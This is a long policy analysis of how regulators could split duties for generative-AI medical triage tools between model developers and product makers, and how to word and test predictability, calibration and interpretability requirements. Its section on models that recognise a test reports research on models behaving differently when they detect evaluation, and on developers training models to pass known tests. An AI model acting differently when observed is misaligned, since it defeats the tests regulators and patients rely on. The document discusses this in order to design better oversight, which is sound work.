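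Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA's August discussion paper, describes two kinds of triage error the assistant can make. Under-escalation may delay care that a patient needs, while over-escalation sends people to hospital unnecessarily and erodes their trust over time.

Suppose 300 of the day's 10,000 patients have an emergency and the assistant misses 1 in 100 of them, or three people a day. Then the developer updates its model, and the assistant starts missing 2 in 100. The product maker has the conversations but may not know that the model has changed, while the developer may never have seen a triage conversation. Only the hospitals find out what happened to the patients, and they see only those who come in.

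| Fact or control | Model developer | Product maker | Hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data and its gaps | Chose the data | Sees a summary at best | Rarely see anything |
| Refusals and content policy | Sets them | Can steer them with instructions, within limits | No control |
| Model version and timing of updates | Decides | Can stay on an old version if the contract allows it | No control |
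| Failures found in the developer's own tests | Knows them | Knows what the developer passes on | Know what the product maker passes on |
| Purpose, instructions, guidelines and filter | May not see them | Decides | Decide only whether to buy |
| Triage conversations | Access depends on the contract | Holds them | Access depends on the contract |
| What happened to the patient | Does not know | Knows if the hospitals report back | Know, for patients who come in |
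| Off switch | Can withdraw the model from every customer | Can withdraw the assistant | Can stop offering it |

### What only the developer can do

The WHO's argument for giving developers duties is based on the first row of the table. A developer makes some decisions, above all about training data, that nobody later in the chain can reverse by using the model correctly. If the data contained few descriptions of heart attacks in women, a product maker can add guidelines and filters, but it is compensating for a gap it can't see and may not know about.

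Refusals are a less obvious example. A developer may train its model to avoid giving medical advice. This is sensible in a general chatbot, but dangerous if it makes a triage assistant stop answering halfway through a conversation about chest pain. The product maker can instruct the model to keep answering, but it can't be sure the instructions will work in every conversation, or after the next update.

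Product makers also have trouble getting information. According to Hall Render, the FDA recognises that they may lack information about a model's training, architecture, evaluation methods, limitations and updates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency asked how a device maker should detect a change in someone else's model, so it presumably has no settled answer. The FDA has also suggested a confidential file that developers could voluntarily submit to it.

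Device makers have long classed components that they did not develop under their own controls as "software of unknown provenance". St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* that the usual requirements for such components don't cover the risks of a pre-trained model. They also quizzed 44 people at a medical device cybersecurity conference in October 2025. Thirty percent reported using pre-trained models in product development, and 9 percent weren't sure whether they did. Only 34 percent classed such a model as software of unknown provenance, while 43 percent called it an "AI component". The audience was small and made up of security specialists, so the percentages may not apply to the whole industry. Still, a duty placed only on product makers would fall partly on firms that don't yet know what they are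 using.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups were lobbying the FDA to place responsibility on technology companies, arguing that the makers of AI tools are best equipped to evaluate them. This is a good argument for not holding doctors responsible, but it doesn't settle whether the duty belongs to the model developer or the product maker, because the company that makes the tool often didn't train the model.

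### Why product makers cannot hand the duty back

A mistake matters far more in a triage assistant than in a tool that drafts discharge letters, even if both run on the same model. The FDA suggests rating risk by what the software does, from giving information to taking action by itself, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. The product maker decides most of this when it designs the product. A model developer could usefully test the bare model on triage questions, but that would not test the assistant built on it.

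According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is clear that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and that evaluating the foundation model is no substitute. This strongly suggests where American policy is heading but does not settle it, because the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is expressly not draft guidance, and the agency left open whether the paper's ideas fit within its existing legal powers.

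Industry bodies have taken a similar position. St John Lynch and colleagues report that the Consumer Technology Association asked the FDA to clarify that developers of foundation models are not subject to its quality system rules for device makers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) called for tests of specific tasks under defined conditions of use and objected to broad claims of "competency". The Chamber's members include both device makers and model developers, so its position doesn't reflect only developers' interest in avoiding regulation.

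Developers also argue that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. That is true, and it is a good reason not to hold them responsible for every use, but it does not excuse them from responsibility for obvious ones, such as people asking a general chatbot released in 2026 about chest pain.

### The WHO's middle position

Technology companies had already made this argument to lawmakers when the WHO wrote its guidance. The guidance reports that several of the largest had been "quietly lobbying" officials, in the European Union and elsewhere, to drop the evaluation of foundation models and oversee only risky applications. The companies said that oversight of the model would "completely shift the burden" to developers.

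The WHO accepts part of this. It says that it may be wrong to hold a developer responsible for all uses of its model, but that it would also be wrong to leave the burden to product makers, deployers and users, who took no part in building the model and may not understand its limits. That would let the companies with the most knowledge and money escape responsibility.

The WHO divides the duty between the developer and the product maker. When a product maker adapts a model for health care with the developer's agreement, both should meet the health care requirements. The product maker's share of the duty should grow as its product departs from the original model in ways the developer can't control. If a triage company trained the model further on its own transcripts, for instance, the developer's test results would no longer describe the model that patients use.

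The WHO does not specify how large a change has to be. One workable rule would require the product maker to rerun the developer's tests on the modified model. If any result changed by more than an agreed margin, the product maker would have to produce its own evidence on what that test measured.

The WHO also does not recommend that regulators assess either every foundation model or only the largest. Its experts worried that assessing every model could "freeze in place" the dominance of the biggest companies, because they might be the only ones able to afford it.

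When a duty is divided, developers may insist that companies further down the supply chain are liable for any harm, while those companies blame the training data, as the WHO describes in its chapter on liability. A drafter can limit this by assigning each item to one named party and avoiding joint duties wherever possible. The table suggests most of the division. The developer would owe evidence about the model's data, refusals, known failures and updates, and the product maker would owe evidence that the finished assistant sends people to the right place. The WHO would allow the parties to settle some of this by contract where the law does not address it, but statutory terms would be safer for a small firm dealing with a large supplier.

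### When the duty should begin

The triage company has declared a medical purpose, so the model developer has a product maker to share the duty with. Assigning the duty is harder for a general chatbot. Suppose a developer offers one directly to the public and states in the terms of use that it is not for medical advice, but it still answers millions of health questions a month. Whether the developer has a duty depends on what triggers it.

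If the duty applies only to products with a declared medical purpose, a one-sentence disclaimer in the chatbot's terms is enough to avoid it. Disclaimers matter less once a product is regulated as a medical device. The WHO cites the view that a disclaimer on a tool for clinical decisions does not exempt it from medical device rules. The FDA suggested in its paper that an instruction may still be an instruction even if it includes "talk to your doctor", and the Chamber of Commerce agreed. But the Chamber also wants the FDA to decide first whether the software is a device, and Covington points out that the FDA's paper gives little help with that question. A disclaimer can therefore still keep software from being regulated as a device.

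If the trigger is **foreseeable medical use**, the duty covers the chatbot's developer. Its terms may even count against it, because a developer that forbids medical use has plainly foreseen it. This trigger can be too broad, since the WHO's wording, "shall or could be used", would cover almost any model that generates text. "Reasonably foreseeable" is narrower, and courts have experience with this sort of standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the owner had still breached its duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. A court could reason similarly about a developer that skipped a few thousand test questions on common emergencies.

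The **actual volume of health questions** is the most direct measure of how many patients a model could harm. It would also cover the chatbot, but only after release, because a new model has no volume before then. A developer could use the figures for the model it is replacing, but a new company has no such figures. Counting also requires someone to sort through private conversations and decide whether, for example, a question about calories is a health question. A developer that wants to avoid the duty would have an incentive not to count.

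The EU AI Act has a way to measure a model's reach without reading conversations. One criterion for designating a model as a systemic risk is its market impact, which the Act presumes to be significant once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This measure would be a bad fit for health care, because a triage company that handles 10,000 patient conversations a day counts as one user.

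**Computing power** is the easiest trigger to verify before release, and it doesn't depend on how the chatbot's terms are worded. Kierans and colleagues defend it by arguing that a general-purpose model's capabilities can make it dangerous whatever its intended use. They are thinking of events such as a model escaping control or helping someone build a weapon. Like the EU's threshold, a compute trigger would miss small models that give patients bad medical advice. It would also catch a huge model that only programmers use. In dealing with bad medical advice, its only advantage is that it spares smaller developers the cost that worried the WHO's experts.

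Reasonably foreseeable use is probably the best of the four triggers, with volume determining how much evidence a developer has to produce. Declared purpose can continue to bring a product under full device law.

### Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert on irresponsible marketing

Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined an app that shows how little a disclaimer can achieve. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, from a Hong Kong company, had an estimated 5 million or more downloads by June 2024. Besides a blood pressure log, it offered an "AI Doctor" built on GPT-4. Users could choose from five cartoon specialists and paid for each message with credits. When they first opened the app, they saw a notice that it was no substitute for professional advice.

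The researchers tried three invented cases, and two physicians judged the answers. The "cardiologist" told a user whose chest pain got worse on the stairs to make an appointment, when the right advice was to get help immediately. The "internist" told a user with chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight that the cause was probably jet lag, and its plan included light exercise. Those symptoms could mean a blood clot in the lung. The third user had lost a sister to cancer, carried the same gene and wrote about not being able to go on. The assistant replied that it was a language model and could not give medical advice, recommended a health care professional, and did not address the risk of suicide.

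Freyer and colleagues consider the app a medical device because of its claimed functions, regardless of its opening notice. They want regulators to use their existing powers against such products, app stores to stop carrying them, and better products to have a clearer route to approval. In their view, a responsible product has a defined purpose, controls that keep its answers within that purpose, suitable testing, and an underlying model whose developer intends or authorises it for health care.

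Three conversations with one app, chosen as an extreme example, can't show how common the problem is. The wider search in November 2024 also covered only a selection of apps, but none of those identified had device approval, and the search found no sign of enforcement in the EU or the US. Gilbert declares share options in Ada Health, which sells a symptom checker already cleared in the EU. He therefore has a financial interest in keeping unapproved rivals out, although the legal argument does not depend on it.

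Their last condition matters most for deciding who owes the duty. Most developers' terms at the time restricted clinical use, so these products were not allowed to use most models. This puts the fault on the app maker, which is partly fair. But it also lets a developer forbid medical use in its terms, keep selling model access to an app with an "AI Doctor" in it, and owe nothing. A developer should be able to rely on its terms only if it takes reasonable steps to enforce them.

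### Blocking or redirecting health questions

A rule that makes developers responsible for foreseeable health uses can exempt those who keep their models out of health care by the methods the WHO describes (refusing licences, blocking health questions, or warning and redirecting the user), provided that these controls work. A clause might read: "A developer owes the duty for any health use that it could reasonably foresee at release, unless its controls prevent that use in at least 95 percent of test conversations." The figure is a placeholder, though China's standard already uses 95 percent for questions that a model should refuse.

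A warning alone should not be enough, because the chatbot's developer could then escape the duty by adding a line to each answer. Redirection also needs its own test, since a person in crisis must reach the right service immediately. The third user in Freyer and colleagues' study received a refusal and a referral, and the reply was still unsafe.

Blocking also takes away good answers along with the bad ones, including from people with no doctor nearby, and a count of harmful answers does not measure that loss. If meeting the duty costs much more than avoiding it by blocking health questions, some developers will block questions that their models answer well. A block trained into the model would also disable the triage assistant, so a developer that wants to serve licensed health products has to apply the block in its public chatbot instead.

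### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. When a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run a copy. The developer cannot see conversations with those copies, count or block health questions, or update the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. The WHO sees benefits in open models because outsiders can inspect them and small organisations can afford them. It acknowledges that their developers would struggle to monitor results, but still holds that the benefits don't remove the need for regulation.

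Many of these models are meant for medicine. St John Lynch and colleagues list more than a dozen that a device maker can download, including BioGPT for biomedical text and BioMistral-7B for medical domains. They also quote Microsoft's notice that its health care models are "not designed or intended to be deployed in clinical settings as-is". The phrase "as-is" implies that Microsoft expects somebody else to adapt the models before they are used with patients. Medical use is therefore foreseeable, but much of the safety work will fall to a company Microsoft may never have heard of.

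Kierans and colleagues would keep developers responsible for harm that occurs after others take up their models, even when it results from misuse. They compare this to nuclear power, where an operator that fails to secure its plant remains liable for what third parties do. Applying this rule strictly to open-weight models would come close to banning them, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of them.

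A more practical approach is to divide the duties at the moment of publication. The developer would be responsible for everything it can do beforehand: checking the data, testing the foreseeable health uses, and publishing the results and known failures with the weights. Because it can't recall the model afterwards, a regulator could reasonably ask it for more evidence before release than it would ask of a developer that keeps its model on its own servers. Whoever then offers a copy to patients would take on the remaining duties, including monitoring the model, updating it and being able to switch it off. A hospital that downloads a model and builds its own triage tool would therefore have the duties of a product maker. A patient who runs a copy on a laptop has no product maker, and is protected only by what the developer did before publication.

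## Requiring predictability: how to state it and test it

A clause that requires "an appropriate level of predictability", as the European Parliament's draft did, lets the developer choose whichever meaning its model already meets. The term has at least four meanings. A triage assistant could be called predictable if it gives the same advice each time it sees the same case, if its advice doesn't change with irrelevant details such as the patient's tone, if it is right about as often as its stated confidence implies, or if it does as well with new patients as it did in testing. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own measure and wording.

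### The same answer to the same case

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but outputs vary even at a temperature of zero (Ong, Ning and colleagues, *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, 2025).

To measure consistency, a tester has to decide when two answers count as the same. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) judged this by whether both answers would lead the patient to do the same thing. In July 2026 they asked three chatbots 150 respiratory questions twice, about ten days apart. The two answers were consistent for 94.0 percent of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3 percent with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7 percent with Grok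 4.1. The researchers used the public websites, so a hidden update between the rounds may explain some of the differences.

Testing predictability by comparing the exact wording of answers across runs would be too strict. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on clinical questions. On one set, the model got the same score in all five runs for 70 to 73 percent of questions, but its answers were identical for only 30 to 42 percent because the wording varied.

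Comparing only whether runs pass or fail is too lax a test of predictability. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that placed orders in a simulated patient record system, running each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs. With the larger of the two models at the higher temperature, 43 tasks led to at least one order, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of these tasks, the runs recorded a different value, dose or test substance. Yet in 22 of the 43, the benchmark gave every run the same verdict, a fail. Both models were small and heavily compressed, so these rates are weak evidence about larger models, but runs of any model could receive the same verdict despite placing different orders.

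A tester who repeats a case only a few times will often miss a rare error. Suppose the triage assistant misjudges one description of a heart attack in 5 percent of runs. If 20 patients a day describe their symptoms that way, on average one a day will get the wrong advice. The chance that a tester sees no error is about 90 percent with two runs and about 60 percent with ten (0.95^10). A tester needs 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once.

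A model also looks more consistent when its developer runs each case fewer times. Five runs of that case would include at least one disagreement 23 percent of the time, and ten runs would do so 40 percent of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of *pairs* of runs that disagree. For this case the expected share is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent, for any number of runs.

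A clause could read: "The developer shall run each listed emergency case at least 60 times, with the settings patients will get. On average, no more than 1 percent of pairs of runs may lead to different patient actions. The developer shall report every case with an unsafe run." Limiting the list to 100 cases would keep the work to 6,000 runs.

Without the words about settings, a developer could pass by testing at a temperature of zero, or by storing the first answer and replaying it. Even with those words, a model that sends everyone to hospital would pass, because its answers are consistent whether or not they are accurate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) uses the term "reliable incorrectness" for a model that is consistent but inaccurate. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, found this when they ran GPT-5.2 ten times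 on 50 written triage cases. The model changed its answer at least once in 10 cases, but it gave the wrong level of urgency every time in 12.

### The same answer when irrelevant details change

Patients describe the same symptoms in different ways. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) defines two measures of how much rewording affects a model's answers. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original cases minus accuracy on the reworded ones. The flip rate is the share of cases whose answer changes after rewording, whether or not either answer was right. The flip rate is the better measure of predictability. If rewording 100 cases makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the accuracy drop is zero even though ten patients get different advice.

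*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with physicians on cases from four medical question sets. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more anxious. Ten physicians and five models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed tests. On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7 percent and the physicians 90.5 percent, but GPT-4o's score fell by 10 points when the tone was colourful.

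Rewriting a case can accidentally change its clinical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision had not changed. On those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. All five models are now old, and the drops would probably be a different size in newer models, but the method would work just as well on them.

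Newer products have the problem too. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its launch in January 2026, using 60 written cases with 16 variants each. In borderline cases, adding a remark that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 percent, though nearly all of the changed answers were still clinically acceptable. The tool's responses to a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills were more worrying. It showed a crisis message in all 16 variants without laboratory results but in none of the 16 that added normal results, even though normal blood tests don't make a suicidal patient safer.

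Some answers that change when a case is reworded would have changed anyway, because a model's answers vary between runs. A tester therefore has to measure how often answers differ both with and without rewording. If they differ in 6 percent of pairs when the wording is identical and in 14 percent when one case is reworded, the rewording accounts for about 8 percentage points.

A suitable clause would be: "If rewording a case does not change the decision of a panel of physicians, the rate of changed patient actions shall be no more than 2 percentage points above the rate for identical cases." The developer shouldn't choose the rewordings, because it could train the model on them. The test also needs some changes that *should* alter the advice, such as adding breathlessness to a cough, since a model that ignores details altogether would otherwise do very well.

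### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

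Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Zero is perfect.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions each, 100 per specialty across 20 specialties, and then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
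| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second on accuracy but fifth on calibration because it was overconfident. Calibration depended more on the medical specialty than on the choice among most of these models. The average calibration error was 0.041 for skin questions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues interpret an error of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong answer in ten, but this is true only if the error comes entirely from overconfidence and the model's stated confidence is high.

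Other studies also find that overconfidence is common, but they differ on what reduces it. The largest model in the GPT-5 family was the best calibrated, whereas *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that larger size did not help open models that answer questions about medical images. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), the training that makes models more useful also inflates their confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers were better calibrated than its stated confidence, though the difference was small for GPT-4o. A product maker can use these probabilities only if the developer exposes them.

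A developer can easily meet a limit on calibration error without helping patients. Suppose a triage assistant assesses 10,000 patients a day and states 94 percent confidence in every answer. It is right for 95 percent of the 9,700 patients without an emergency and 62 percent of the 300 with one. It gives 9,401 right answers in total, so its calibration error is almost zero, but it misjudges 114 emergencies a day.

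The requirement therefore has to apply separately to emergencies, and the model has to state lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. One version is: "For each named health use and each level of urgency, average stated confidence shall be within 5 percentage points of accuracy. In at least 80 percent of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, the right one shall have the higher confidence." A developer can also improve its figures by having the model decline hard questions, so the developer should report how many questions the model declines.

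All this assumes that the patient sees a number, but *When Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that most chatbots express confidence in words. A score that a tester extracts afterwards may not match the tone of the original answer, so the tester should also ask ordinary readers how sure the answer sounded. Even for numerical scores, the scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* found calibration results in only a minority of studies.

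### Results that carry over to new patients

Regulators want to know how a model will behave after release, and the fourth meaning comes closest to that. Janiszewski and colleagues built a triage system in which GPT-5.2 answers yes-or-no questions from a set of nursing guidelines and a fixed rule turns the answers into advice. On 566 cases written for those guidelines, the system was right 95 percent of the time, while the model alone was right 47 percent of the time. On two sets of cases written by other researchers, the system's accuracy fell to 41 and 58 percent.

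Clinical experts judged that the outside cases lacked detail and that a nurse would have asked a follow-up question. That is a fair defence of the system, but real patients also leave out details. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that gaps like this come from unstated assumptions, for example that users write clearly and ask only once. It also argues that a better benchmark cannot settle all of these assumptions.

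The format of a test can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for the emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responded by testing five leading models on 17 scenarios. Accuracy rose by 6.4 points when the messages read like a patient's own and the models could answer freely. In every trial, the models recognised diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency that ChatGPT Health had sometimes missed. A developer may therefore report more failures than patients would meet if it forces the model to choose a letter, or fewer if it tests with tidy, complete cases.

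The natural way to measure predictability is to have someone else check the developer's forecast. A clause could read: "For each named health use, the developer shall state before release the rate of severe errors it expects, with a 95 percent interval and the assumptions behind it. An independent tester shall then measure the rate on cases from at least three sources that the developer has not seen." If the measured rate is above the interval, the developer did not understand its model well enough to release it for that use. The clause also needs to set a maximum width for the interval, because otherwise a developer could avoid being wrong by making it very wide.

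### How many cases a safety claim needs

Suppose the triage assistant makes no severe errors in 3,000 independent test cases. Its true rate of severe errors may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no severe errors in the test is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n after n cases without an error. If the assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, the test result is compatible with about ten severe errors a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take 30,000 test cases without a severe error.

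Choosing the cases well takes less work than adding more. If the 3,000 cases reflect ordinary use, only about 90 are emergencies, because 3 percent of the assistant's patients have one. No misses in 90 gives an upper bound on the miss rate of about 3.3 percent, or ten of the 300 emergencies each day. If all 3,000 cases were emergencies and none were missed, the bound would be 1 in 1,000, or about one missed emergency every three days. The developer would then need a separate set of ordinary cases to show that the assistant doesn't send everyone to hospital.

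The calculation depends on the word "independent". Developers often build a large test set by writing a few scenarios and varying the age, sex or phrasing. If the assistant handles one version of an asthma attack correctly, it will probably handle the next version correctly too, so the second case adds little. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions per scenario and r is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. It is only approximate when a test finds no errors, but it shows the scale of the problem:

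| 3,000 clean test cases | Worth about | Upper bound | Severe errors a day it allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All independent | 3,000 cases | 0.1% | 10 |
| 100 scenarios in 30 versions, correlation 0.5 | 194 cases | 1.5% | 155 |
| 100 scenarios in 30 versions, correlation 1 | 100 cases | 3% | 300 |

The best-known figure on ChatGPT Health has this weakness. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that the tool gave insufficiently urgent advice in 33 of 64 emergency responses, or 52 percent. If the responses came from 64 unrelated patients, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 39 to 64 percent. But they covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The tool failed in 28 of 32 asthma responses and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it failed in none of 128 responses.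 The asthma failure is serious, but the 52 percent figure mostly reflects which two emergencies the researchers chose.

Repeated runs can also be correlated. Suppose the heart attack error appears only when the service is under heavy load, which happens 5 percent of the time. Ten runs in the same minute then reveal no more than one run would, and they miss the error 95 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if the runs were independent. Testers should spread their runs over different days and hours, and any clause that sets a minimum sample should define it in scenarios, not cases or runs.

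### Errors that the scoring misses

A clean result can also be trusted only if the scorer notices every severe error. Hallucinations, false statements that sound plausible, are the hardest to notice. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define a medical hallucination broadly, as any misleading medical content that a model generates. They observe that patients often lack the knowledge to check what they read. In their experiments, step-by-step reasoning and web search made hallucinations less common but did not eliminate them.

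Studies of more recent models give very different rates:

- *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models on chest X-rays and detected hallucinations in about 71 percent of outputs from both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, using automatic keyword matching.
- *RxScribe Bench* (2026) had four models read Indian outpatient prescriptions. They averaged between 2.3 fabrications per run (Muse Spark 1.2) and 3.7 (Claude Opus 5), with GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in between. Most of the fabrications about medicines were wrong generic names, which the prescriptions don't print and the models had to infer.
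- *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 beat the average senior resident on an orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, even when the answer was right.

These studies count different things, so their figures can't be ranked. A limit on "the hallucination rate" would therefore mean little unless the clause defined the task, the error and the unit.

The scoring method can fail too. Many health benchmarks use rubrics, which are checklists of points that a good answer should contain or avoid. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers that OpenAI's o3 model gave on three benchmarks, had another model insert one medical error into each, and scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. The most common result on each benchmark was a tie. On HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, the original had a 60 percent chance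 of outscoring the altered version, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors and judged that about 80 percent could change the diagnosis or treatment.

Wrong doses were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often, because nobody can list every wrong number in advance. A fact-checker based on web search flagged about 78 percent of a sample of errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged claims in 55 percent of the unaltered answers. Farrow and colleagues could not tell how many of those claims were real errors.

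The regulator can use planted errors to correct the upper bound. If the scoring catches only half of the planted severe errors, a clean result on 3,000 cases supports a bound of 2 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, and the triage assistant could be making 20 severe errors a day. The duty could require the developer to report this detection rate for each type of error and divide the bound by it. Someone outside the company should choose the planted errors, because a developer could pick errors that its scoring catches easily.

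### Models that recognise a test

Tests predict later behaviour poorly if the model acts differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the evidence on this. When asked, leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. Altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about testing in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. In another, such edits had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

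*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated test awareness on 37 open models. It argues that different benchmarks measure different kinds of awareness, and that safety claims can mislead if they don't specify which kind. It is much less clear how much this affects ordinary medical answers. A written case that lists age, oxygen saturation and medical history in a neat order does look like a test, and few patients write that way.

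A tester can estimate the effect by presenting the same cases twice, once as an obvious exam and once as an ordinary patient's messages, and comparing the rates of severe error. Part of any difference will come from the format, as in the dispute over ChatGPT Health, but a regulator needs to know about the difference whatever its cause. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests isn't enough, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The requirement could be: "The developer shall report results for cases that are written as patients write, submitted through the product patients use, and not marked as tests." A developer could still train its model to behave well on anything resembling a known test, so some of the cases should be new each time.

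### Whether any test before release can be enough

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that no test before release can guarantee how a model will behave afterwards. They write that regulators treat benchmarks like crash tests. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can expect it to withstand one at 60, because they know from physics which factors determine the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of what determines a language model's answer, so a good result on one set of questions doesn't guarantee a good result on the next.

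Stanovsky and colleagues support this with an experiment on 11 open models. They took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing only details such as punctuation, capital letters and the phrasing of the instruction. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by as much as 20. Some models refused a question about suicide methods in one version and answered it in another. For high-risk uses, the researchers would rely instead on human oversight and audits of real-world outputs.

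They are right that a guarantee is impossible, but regulators don't require one for medicines or devices either. If 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none has liver failure, the rule of three gives the same upper bound of 1 in 1,000. The regulator weighs that risk against the benefit, approves the drug for certain patients and continues to monitor it. The experiment also shows that a tester can measure how much a score depends on wording, so a regulator could require the worst result across 20 wordings to meet the limit, not just the average.

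The comparison works fairly well for a narrow product. The triage assistant has one job and one group of users, so its maker can collect a realistic sample of their messages. The maker can also restrict what the model decides. When Janiszewski and colleagues limited GPT-5.2 to guideline questions, the share of cases in which its answers changed between runs fell from 20 to 6 percent, and no case was wrong in all ten runs.

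It fails for a general chatbot because the upper bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Drug trials don't sample future patients perfectly, but every tablet has the same contents, and biology gives some grounds for extending the result from one adult to another. Doctors and pharmacists also help keep the drug away from people it was never meant for. Even so, Ong and colleagues note that regulators struggle to track the use of medicines outside their approved purposes. A general chatbot has no approved purpose. People can type anything, in any language, with a photograph attached or after an hour of talk about something else. A developer has no list of these inputs to sample from and no theory for judging which of them resemble the ones it tested.

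So a developer that has tested enough chest pain questions from adults writing in English can honestly give an upper bound for those questions, but not for "health questions" in general. A predictability duty should therefore require the developer to list the uses, languages and kinds of patient that each figure covers, and to state that it has no figure for the rest.

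## Requiring interpretability: what an explanation must achieve

Pre-release tests will miss some errors, and developers often count on people to catch the rest. A nurse who reviews the triage assistant's advice might notice that it overlooked a symptom, especially if she can see why it gave that advice. The European Parliament's draft required "interpretability" without specifying who should be able to interpret what, so a developer could claim to have met the requirement in at least four ways.

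### Four things a rule could demand

| What the rule demands | Who can use it | For which decision | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure about how the developer built the model | Regulator, product maker | Whether to allow or buy the model, and what to test | Explains no single answer |
| Sources for each claim | Clinician, and some patients | Whether to believe the claim | The source may not exist or may not support the claim |
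| The model's own written reasoning | Clinician, patient | Whether to follow the advice | May have little to do with what produced the answer |
| Analysis of the model's internal workings | Developer, or a regulator with access | Whether to release the model, and how to repair or monitor it | Needs specialists and the model's weights |

The AI Act's documentation duties mostly concern disclosure. If a developer discloses that its model's training data contained little Portuguese, a product maker in Lisbon knows to test the model's Portuguese first, but the disclosure is little help to a nurse treating a patient.

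Sources are the easiest to check, because a clinician can open the cited guideline and look for the dose. But this takes time and shows only whether the claim is right, not why the model made it. Sources can also be false. GPT-5 fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references on the orthopaedic exam described earlier.

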